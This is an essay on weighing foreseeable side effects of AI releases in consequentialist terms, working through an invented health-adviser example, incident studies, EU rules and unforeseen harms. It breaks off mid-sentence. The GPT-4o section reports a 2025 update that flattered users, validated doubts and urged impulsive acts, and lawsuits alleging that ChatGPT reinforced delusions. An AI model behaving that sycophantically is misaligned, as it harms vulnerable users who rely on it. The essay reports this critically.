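# Foreseeable Side Effects in Consequentialist Decisions to Build or Release AI Systems

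## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

A foreseeable side effect of an AI system is an effect that is neither the system's purpose nor a means to that purpose, and that a reasonably careful developer would have predicted. Harmful side effects complicate the decision to build or release a system. For example, a translation system for hospitals lets doctors treat patients they otherwise could not talk to, but it will occasionally mistranslate a dose. The developer knows this before the first hospital signs up, and someone, such as a product manager, a board or a regulator, still has to decide whether the system should go ahead.

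Better engineering does not always resolve the question. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, distinguishes harm caused by a technical failure from harm that occurs without one, through intended behaviour or misuse. A developer can fix a bug, but removing harm that comes from intended behaviour can also remove some of the product's benefit.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an option is right depends only on how good its outcomes are compared with those of the alternatives. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who measured outcomes in happiness. Consequentialists can also count other things as good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists satisfied desires, knowledge, freedom and fairness among the candidates. Whatever they count as good, consequentialists do not reject an option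 merely because they predict it will cause harm, or excuse the harm merely because the purpose is good. Other moral theories give weight to how the harm comes about. Under the doctrine of double effect, for example, a harm may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect when the same harm would be wrong as a means.

### Which outcomes count

Consequentialists disagree about which outcomes make a choice right. On the actual-outcome version, rightness depends only on what really happens. On the expected-outcome version, it depends on the outcomes the decider predicts, each weighted by the probability the decider gives it. On the foreseeable-outcome version, it depends on what a reasonably careful decider would have predicted. An outcome is foreseen if the decider did predict it, and carelessness is roughly the failure to foresee a foreseeable outcome.

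*Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, illustrates the difference with an example. Bob must choose between two medical procedures for a patient. Procedure A is certain to cause ten minutes of pain. Procedure B has a 90% chance of causing no pain and a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes of pain, so its expected pain is 0.1 × 20, or two minutes. Bob picks B, and the patient suffers twenty minutes of pain.

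Bob chose wrongly on the actual-outcome version, since A would have hurt less. He chose rightly on the expected-outcome version, despite the bad luck. He also chose rightly on the foreseeable-outcome version, provided that a careful doctor would have put the risk at one in ten too. The last two versions differ only when the forecast is careless. Suppose we change the essay's case so that a test result in the patient's file raised the risk to seven in ten, and Bob never opened the file. A careful forecast for B is now fourteen minutes of pain, which is worse than A.

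| Version | Careful forecast, bad luck | File unread, same result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Expected outcomes, on Bob's own probabilities | Right | Right |
| Foreseeable outcomes | Right | Wrong |

Defenders of the actual-outcome version accept some odd verdicts. If a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes, she did wrong, though the Stanford entry reports that they call this blameless wrongdoing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes softening this by giving "right" two senses. A doctor who diagnoses brilliantly and prescribes the pill any responsible doctor would choose has acted rightly in the moral sense, even if an unknown virus makes the pill harmful and therefore wrong in the objective sense. The philosopher Alan Hajek raises a deeper objection in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and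 Counterfactuals*. Ranking options by actual outcomes requires facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and he thinks the assumption that such facts exist is highly dubious. He also thinks the problem affects several other moral theories, so switching to forecasts may not avoid it entirely.

The foreseeable-outcome version of consequentialism is the right one for a developer, because nobody knows the actual outcomes when the decision is made. Those outcomes are useful later for correcting the forecasts. A version that counts only the outcomes the developer happened to predict would reward a company for running no tests, since it would then predict no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia entry describes a still stricter version, called Reasonable Consequentialism. Under it, a man who turns away a charity collector because he can't be bothered does not act rightly,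 even if the charity's leaflet, which he never reads, would have revealed that the charity spreads tuberculosis. He did what a careful person would have done, but without thinking. By the same standard, a developer who releases a beneficial system without forecasting its effects has not acted rightly.

### Expected value and the baseline

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr Jill can give her patient one of three drugs or nothing. Drug B will certainly cure him, with some discomfort, an outcome Feldman values at +75. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him perfectly (+100) and the other would kill him (−100), but Jill cannot tell which is which.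 Giving him nothing is worth −50. A and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug B therefore has the highest expected value, 75, even though Jill knows that one of the other two drugs would turn out better.

A developer usually wants to know what difference an option makes, and for that the calculation needs a baseline: what would happen if the developer did not take the option under discussion. Write *a* for the option, *b* for the baseline, Pr(*O*|*a*) for the probability of outcome *O* if the developer takes option *a*, and V(*O*) for the value of that outcome. Then, summing over all the possible outcomes:

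Net value of *a* = Σ Pr(*O*|*a*) × V(*O*) − Σ Pr(*O*|*b*) × V(*O*)

With "give nothing" as Jill's baseline, drug B has a net value of 75 − (−50) = 125, and A and C have net values of 50 each. Subtracting the same baseline from every option never changes their order, but it keeps a system from getting credit or blame for things that would have happened anyway. For example, criminals break into computers without AI, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which calculates the expected harm from cyberattacks, separates the baseline harm from the extra harm that AI makes possible.

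The baseline is a forecast of the world without the product, and it is easy to get wrong because that world will also change. Doctors improve, and other companies may release something similar, which would make the developer replaceable to some degree. A developer who uses last year's statistics as the baseline assumes that nothing else will change.

The baseline also has to stay the same while the developer compares options, and a common definition of harm makes it easy to break this rule. As *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes it, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This definition works with two options but can fail with three. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example of three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful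 than A.

A toy case with invented health scores shows how counting the people who lose out can create such a loop. Three patients would score 1, 2 and 3 on drug A; 2, 3 and 1 on drug B; and 3, 1 and 2 on drug C. Switching from A to B makes one patient worse off and two better off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. A committee that counts only losers and winners at each switch could keep switching forever. The scores add up to 6 on every drug, so the drugs tie when compared by total. Sawant and Stensrud recommend defining harm through expected utility, which here means the same as expected value, because the resulting rankings cannot loop.

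Developers have to supply the formula's inputs themselves. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) point out that reasonable people can disagree about how good an outcome is, how likely it is, and how much the distant future should count. Card and Smith also regard any choice of values as partly political. Two honest developers can therefore use the same formula and reach opposite answers, so it is useful to find out which input they disagree about.

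### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

None of this requires anyone to calculate consequences before acting. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argued that critics who call utilitarianism unworkable confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford entry compares this with golf: the laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but golfers don't need to calculate the forces before they swing. Bentham did not expect people to apply his calculus before every moral judgment.

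While people calculate, they are not doing any good, so David Cummiskey advises in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020) that they deliberate only when it is likely to lead to better results. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz develops this into a paradox in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* Taking whichever option the calculation would pick straight away gets the same result and saves the effort, so decision theory seems to imply that people should never calculate. But the decider doesn't know which option that is.

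Philosophers also disagree about how much a moral theory must guide the person deciding. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, contrasts Jackson, who held that a guide to action must be something the agent can have in mind, with Peter Railton, who held that actual results determine what is right and treated the best way of deciding as an empirical question. In practice the gap between them is small, because neither insists on conscious calculation. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules. One reason to want rules is that people miscalculate, and a company whose revenue depends on a launch has an incentive to err in favor of launching. A fixed rule such as "no release until outsiders have tested it" may do more good than a fresh estimate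 each time.

Feldman has the most damaging objection to using expected value as a procedure. He divides the procedure into nine steps: list the alternatives, list every possible outcome of the first one, give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply, add up, repeat for the other alternatives, find the highest total and act on it. He argues that Dr Jill can't complete even the first step, because doctors in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in any dose or combination. The second step is no easier, since each "outcome" is a complete way the world might go afterwards. Feldman concludes that expected utility is even harder to work out than the actual utility it was supposed to replace.

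Feldman's objection to the full procedure is right. A developer can make a cruder comparison of a few options on the few outcomes that seem to matter most. This is probably worth the effort for a launch that affects millions of people and is hard to reverse. But it might not lead to the same choice as the full calculation, especially if it leaves out a harm that nobody thought of. Feldman also asks how Jill would know which outcomes are salient, and appealing to good judgment does not really answer him.

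### What belongs in the list of options

A decision can go wrong when someone lists the alternatives, before anyone has estimated any probabilities. If Dr Jill leaves drug B off her list, she considers only whether to give drug A. Giving A has an expected value of 0 and doing nothing has −50, so she correctly calculates that giving A maximises expected value between the two, even though it has an even chance of killing her patient.

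"Release or not" is usually too short in the same way. Card and Smith make the point with a relative who asks for a loan: a consequentialist would also consider investing the money or lending it to someone in greater need. For an AI system the missing entries tend to be these:

- Delay, which buys time for testing and repair and gives up the benefits in the meantime.
- A narrower product. The hospital translator could handle conversation and leave doses to a human interpreter.
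- A restricted release, to fewer users or only to users the developer has vetted.
- A route to the same benefit without AI, such as hiring more interpreters. A company is unlikely to suggest this one, because it has nothing to sell.

Some recent work on AI release compares more than two options. *R-BED* allows four decisions: deploy, restrict, remediate or stop. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares several kinds of access to the most advanced models as of June 2026. It estimates that expected harm exceeds the acceptable limit when a model is open to the public through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model), and also under ordinary access with strong safeguards. Expected harm is clearly below the limit when only the company uses the model. Access for trusted customers might be acceptable, but only if independent audits show that the safeguards work. The numbers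 are illustrative, and the paper calls for better data to replace them. The comparison is still useful because a yes-or-no question would have missed the trusted-customer option, which audits could settle.

Even a thorough analysis can address the wrong question, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to justify why they face this decision and not another. They treat this justification as a requirement that someone can fail to meet even if they understand the system, the safety argument and the stakes. They also expect the decision to change during the analysis, for example by narrowing to less critical uses than the developer first planned.

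A list of only two options is a warning sign, and so is a longer list that gives numbers only for "release". A list can also be too long, like Feldman's list of 24,000 drugs. Cummiskey's point about the time and effort that deliberating takes suggests stopping when one more option is unlikely to change the choice.

### The health-adviser example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company has built a health adviser, an AI system that tells people whether to see a doctor based on their symptoms. If the company releases it, 10 million people will use it. Each year it will prevent 900 deaths by sending people to a doctor early enough for a diagnosis to save them, and cause 300 deaths by wrongly telling people they are fine, so that they stay at home. The 900 and the 300 are different people. Compared with a baseline in which the company never releases the adviser and nobody else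 offers one, the net gain is 600 lives a year.

That works out to about one user in 11,000 saved and one in 33,000 killed. The purpose is earlier diagnosis. False reassurance is neither part of that purpose nor a means to it, so the 300 deaths are a side effect. They are a foreseen side effect because the company's forecast includes them. They could happen without any malfunction, because an adviser that tells some people they don't need to see a doctor will sometimes be wrong.

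The company has four options: never release the adviser, release it now, spend a year on work that cuts the deaths it causes from 300 a year to 100, or release it first to one user in ten.

| Option | Deaths prevented per year | Deaths caused per year | Net lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Now | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| After a year of work | 0 in the first year, then 900 | 0 in the first year, then 100 | 0 in the first year, then 800 |
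| First to one user in ten | 90 | 30 | 60 while the limit lasts |

The last row assumes that the first million users resemble the other nine million. If the company starts with volunteers, who may be younger or quicker to see a doctor anyway, its early figures might not apply to everyone else.

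## Listing the side effects before release

The health adviser's table counts only one side effect, deaths from false reassurance, so any other side effect counts as zero in the expected-value calculation. A careful developer would expect others. Some users will see a doctor unnecessarily, which takes appointments from other patients. Some will worry for weeks about a harmless symptom. The company will hold records of 10 million people's symptoms, which thieves may want.

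### Methods for finding side effects

Most developers can start from an existing list. A risk taxonomy sorts harms into categories, and a risk repository collects entries from many taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds 967 risks drawn from 43 frameworks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is much coarser, with five broad areas ranging from crime and misuse to catastrophic risks. The developer goes through the categories with a description of the product and asks how each harm could come about.

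Listing side effects before release takes little effort and gives a broad list, but the entries are often too vague to act on. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) quotes one developer's entry for a text-to-video model, "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to scams, fake political endorsements or nothing harmful at all. The paper recommends that every entry at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur. For the health adviser, "A woman having a heart attack reports jaw pain and nausea, and the adviser tells her to rest" is a better entry than "misinformation" because somebody can test it.

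An impact assessment starts from the product and the people it affects. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes two safety engineering techniques for doing this. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team lists each step of a process, how it can go wrong, and the cause and impact of each failure. The health adviser's process might have four steps: the user describes symptoms, the system asks follow-up questions, the system judges the urgency, and the user acts on the advice. In system theoretic process analysis, the team first lists everyone with a stake and what they could lose, then maps how the parts of the system control one another. The second technique is better at finding harms that arise when every part works, such as crowded doctors' surgeries. Both techniques depend on how the team expects people to use the product,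 and the team may not expect a worried parent to type in a baby's symptoms.

Testing before release is the method most likely to show how often side effects occur as well as what they are. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests updates to ChatGPT. It uses automated tests to score the model on things like mathematics and personality, and experienced staff chat with it. Safety tests, which mostly concern malicious users, can block a launch. For the most advanced models, red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) look for new risks. A small number of users also try the new version, and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

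Tests tend to miss rare harms. If each user has a probability *p* of suffering a harm, a test with *n* users will miss it entirely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The health adviser causes 3 deaths per 100,000 users each year. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, the company would have to follow about 100,000 users for a year, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A test that large is already a small release, and the company would still have to work out that the adviser had caused the death. The false reassurances that lead to these deaths are much more common, so it is better to test for them. The company could run the adviser on old medical records with known diagnoses, count the false reassurances, and estimate how many would have been fatal.

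Experts can also reason forward from what a system can do. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a cautious method, which starts from plausible extensions of existing AI, holds today's laws, companies and habits roughly fixed, and asks which features of the system make particular harms or benefits more likely. This identifies hazards and the reasons for them without predicting how everything will turn out. The essay is cautious because earlier predictions have a poor record. Some writers predicted that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and others that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. Such scenarios tend to leave out how people adapt a technology to their own purposes. Experts who concentrate on the worst outcomes also have little to offer about milder, more likely ones.

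A team can use all of these methods without speaking to anyone the product will affect. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead surveyed the public, drawing partly on Card and Smith's account of consequentialism. The 295 respondents came from an online panel in the United States, with recruitment balanced across ten groups by ethnicity and age. Each participant chose a task that AI might change drastically and described the harms that misuse and poor performance could cause. Participants then described the harms and benefits if nobody ever used AI for that task. Three of the researchers developed a set of categories from about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4 applied them to the rest. Its agreement with the human coders ranged from 0.51 to 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

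When asked about misuse, 35.3% of participants described social or psychological effects, such as manipulation, and 9.5% described overreliance. Some expected poor AI to damage trust in doctors and other institutions, which Mun and colleagues consider an addition to the experts' lists. A survey like this is less useful for finding technical faults that the public never sees. Participants also chose their own tasks, so their answers are more about AI in general than about any particular product.

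The questions about not developing the technology interest a consequentialist most because they concern the baseline. About a third of participants (32.9%) thought going without AI would limit human potential, for example by wasting people's time, and 26.1% mentioned lost information or access to services. Another 16.6% saw no harm in it. Participants' ratings of the harm of *not* developing an application predicted their approval of it better than any other rating, including the harm of developing it. Mun and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to ask about both scenarios. But 54.9% of those who opposed their chosen application also thought the general technology should not exist, compared with 13.9% of all participants, so some of the ratings may express an attitude that participants already had.

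A developer who asks both questions has to avoid counting the same thing twice. Preventing 900 deaths is a benefit of releasing the health adviser, and those same deaths are a harm of never releasing it, so a company that counted both would credit the adviser with saving 1,800 lives.

### Comparing lists with recorded harms

No method can show that a list of side effects is complete, but researchers can compare lists with what later went wrong. Rao and colleagues began with 461,181 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of July 2024. Developers use these documents to describe their models. Most of the cards listed no risks. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections said nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled.

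GPT-4o extracted the individual risks from the remaining cards and sorted them into seven categories. Its sorting agreed with a human's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' 37,401 mentions with the MIT repository, which stood for researchers' predictions, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical limitations (37%). Those categories made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. In four other categories the shares were:

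| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The figures don't fully support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The study compares shares of attention and doesn't check whether anyone had predicted a particular incident. These shares can differ even when the predictions were right, because a harm may appear only once in a list of risks but is counted in a record of incidents every time it happens. Suppose a developer lists ten risks, including fraud, and fraud later makes up half of all incidents. Fraud would then be 10% of the list and 50% of the incidents, even though the developer predicted every one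 of those frauds.

Rao and colleagues also counted repeated entries when calculating the developers' shares, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of other sections. A sentence in a popular model's card therefore counts again each time someone copies it. The incidents involve quite different systems, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, so it would be unfair to blame someone who shared a language model for not mentioning that risk.

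Li and colleagues offer better evidence about the kinds of harm that lists miss. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases. Two researchers trained together on a random 10%, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of causes. When a report didn't make clear what had happened, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

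Their final list had 41 kinds of harm, and only one was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems." For example, several magazines closed their submission portals after a flood of AI-written stories. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents. The coders found only six incidents in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use.

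These results suggest that the field as a whole had already named most kinds of *reported* harm. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers built their first categories from existing taxonomies, which makes familiar harms easier to find. They also worked from public reports, so they could not see what each developer had anticipated. A company may have caused a harm that was in a published taxonomy but not on its own list.

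The way people compile incident records affects every comparison between predicted and recorded harms. Journalists like to cover deepfakes of famous people, and companies rarely announce problems they found in their own testing. The databases define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over months may never be recorded. Li and colleagues give dependence, isolation and the loss of critical thinking as examples. Overreliance made up 2% of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' study and 7% of researchers' predictions, but with these gaps in the records, the difference doesn't show whether the researchers exaggerated.

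Recording more incidents would not remove the bias. The AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026), but contributors are inconsistent in filling in the optional fields that classify the harm. Official reporting could help because it need not depend on what newspapers choose to cover, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

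Successful warnings also distort the comparison, because a good prediction can look like a false alarm once people have acted on it. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that discrimination by machine-learning systems has done less damage than the literature led people to fear, partly because researchers exposed the biases early and developers responded. This is plausible for discrimination, but the same argument could excuse any failed prediction, so anyone who uses it should name the changes that the warning brought about.

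### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

Researchers can list a harm years before anyone knows how large it is. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind, listed the risk that people would rely too much on chatbots that seem human. Its example was a chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist. Users might respond socially to a chatbot even when they knew it was a machine. The taxonomy classed overreliance as an "anticipated risk" whose likelihood needed more analysis.

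*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a forum for Replika, a companion chatbot, and found patterns of emotional dependence. Posts from a forum for enthusiasts can show that dependence occurs, but not how common it is.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's public account of the model's tests and risks, listed emotional reliance as a risk. Early testers had used language that might show a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI wrote that a more diverse range of users and independent studies would help define the risk, and that it intended to study the risk further. It gave no estimate of how many people would come to rely on the model.

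On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It acknowledged that its staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but that none of its launch tests measured it. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process either. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

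Users' approval was a poor test for this harm, because sycophantic models please people and so tend to do well in trials that measure approval. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thought this had probably made the problem worse. Other developers should check whether the harm they have listed would raise or lower the number they are using to decide on release.

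OpenAI published its first estimates of scale in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. A partly overlapping 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07%, or 700 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

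These are rough estimates of how many users show signs. Automated detection of rare conditions produces many false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it will find 99 of the 100 who have the condition and flag 9,999 who don't. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved. The figures are also weekly, so the share of users who show signs of attachment over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week.

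The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning doesn't measure the harm ChatGPT causes. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, so the developer again has to compare with the baseline. Suppose that, of the 1,500 people per million who show these signs, ChatGPT makes 30 worse and persuades 45 to get help they would not otherwise have sought. If it instead made 45 worse and persuaded 30 to get help, the published share would still be 0.15%, but ChatGPT would harm more of these people than it helped.

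OpenAI also reported that an updated model had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. OpenAI judged the replies by its own standards, and the figure does not show how the users fared. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. More than a year after the system card had named the risk, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

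When OpenAI later moved ChatGPT users off GPT-4o, some protested as though they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes a user who saw the model as a companion called Rui, and for whom Rui ceased to exist when the model changed. Such users also said the model had given them real emotional support. These accounts illustrate the attachment but don't measure it. Withdrawing a product that people depend on therefore has side effects too, and these belong in the list for that option.

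Several families have gone to court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed several kinds of misuse, including "unforeseeable use". It also notes that OpenAI's terms forbade users to ask for advice about suicide, which suggests that the company had foreseen this use. OpenAI could still argue that it had not foreseen how its safeguards would fail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. Tests using short exchanges could easily miss failures in long ones.

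By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, and another from the state of Florida. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, some plaintiffs allege that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch before Google. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026. One of the few rulings so far came on 13 April 2026, in a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge decided only that two suits over the deaths could continue at the same time, not whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. Even a verdict on causation would concern a single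 family, and a developer would still need to know the average effect across all users.

OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm in 2024 but had no forecast of its size, which depends on how many people use the product, what share of them become reliant, and how much worse off they are as a result. Some of these factors changed after launch. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and the April update changed how the model behaved towards them.

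In May 2024, even a careful developer could not have predicted the figure of 0.15%, but it could have written down a plausible range, chosen something to measure and set a level at which it would act. OpenAI eventually counted signs of attachment in ordinary conversations. It had plenty of such conversations within weeks of the launch, so it is hard to see why the counting had to wait until 2025.

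The distinction matters because the expected-value formula cannot include a harm without a number. In practice, people mention such a harm in a document and then leave it out of the decision. If the health adviser's company had written only that the system "may sometimes give false reassurance", nobody could tell whether it would cause 300 deaths a year or 1,300. At 300, the adviser would save a net 600 lives a year, but at 1,300 it would cause a net 400 deaths.

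### What EU law requires developers to list

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, the developer must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with what it learns after release. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

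"Reasonably foreseeable" is close to the standard that a consequentialist developer should use anyway, but the law requires a shorter list than a consequentialist needs. The Act's duty for high-risk systems covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or information for users. If the health adviser would cause some deaths however well the company built it, a consequentialist would still have to count those deaths. The duty also leaves out benefits and the harms of not releasing the system.

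Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

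The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing possible risks, using what they know about the model and similar models, including past incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic.

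The open search matters most for harms like emotional reliance, which a signatory could leave out if it checked only the four named risks. When lonely people depend on a chatbot, no weapon or cyberattack is involved, and the harm fits "harmful manipulation" badly if nobody is trying to manipulate them. The search gives the company a reason to include this harm, but the company still has to estimate its size to judge whether it is large enough to count as systemic.

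## Allowing for side effects nobody has thought of

Even the Code's open search can leave gaps in a developer's list. Confirming that the list is complete would require a list of every possible harm, and a developer who had that could use it instead. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem in early AI research, which is how to specify everything an action does *not* change. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room would also have to tell it not to disturb the vase or anything else in the room.

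Some harms appear only when a product reaches people its designers did not have in mind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only once the product was on sale in Asia.

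The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gives a broader account of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. Sometimes they don't know enough, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want the intended result too much to consider other effects, or hold values that commit them to acting regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. A longer taxonomy of side effects helps with ignorance, but it does little when a company doesn't want to look for them. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always bad.

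An unlisted harm is one that nobody had thought of when the decision was made, so nobody gave it a probability. A harm that appears in a published taxonomy but not in the company's own file doesn't qualify, because it was foreseeable and the company should have listed it. A careful developer can foresee that there will probably be some unlisted harm without being able to say what it is, so it is a mistake to leave such harm out of the decision.

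### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Under risk, a decider knows which events are possible and how likely each one is, as with dice. Under uncertainty, as the economist Frank Knight used the word in 1921, she knows which events are possible but can't assign probabilities to them. For example, the health adviser's company may know that thieves could steal its records but have no idea how likely that is. Under unawareness, she doesn't know what the possible events are.

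*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts advanced AI with medicine. Regulators reviewing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make this counting possible. AI risk analysts often can't describe the event whose probability they want to estimate.

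Expected value needs a probability and a value for every outcome. A developer might try to close the gap by adding an entry for "anything else". If the listed outcomes have probabilities that add up to 0.95, the new entry gets the remaining 0.05:

Expected value = Σ Pr(*O*) × V(*O*) over the listed outcomes + 0.05 × V(anything else)

The last term has no definite value, because V(anything else) would be an average over outcomes that nobody has described or assigned probabilities to. If that average is −100, the total falls by 5, and if it is −100,000, the total falls by 5,000. The 0.05 is also a guess, because the developer had to decide how much probability to leave for unlisted outcomes.

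In 2013 the decision theorists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how probabilities should change when someone thinks of a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities all fall by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the company is sure that the adviser's main problem in its first year will be either crowded surgeries (60%) or stolen records (40%). Someone then points out that insurers might demand to see users' records, and the company gives this a 20% chance of being the main problem. Under the rule, crowding falls to 48% and theft to 32%, still a ratio of three to two.

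In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule does not hold in general, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If insurers want the records, the records may be worth more to thieves, and theft should then become more likely relative to crowding. This objection seems right, but neither side can tell the company how much probability to set aside before anyone has thought of the insurers. A later model by Karni and Vierø lets the decider attach a utility to discovering something she can't yet imagine. That utility may express her fear or excitement about the unknown, but it doesn't measure how much unforeseen harm there is.

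### Cluelessness and the reply that unknown effects cancel

Consequentialists usually count an action's effects however distant, and James Lenman based an objection on this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim around 100 BC, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

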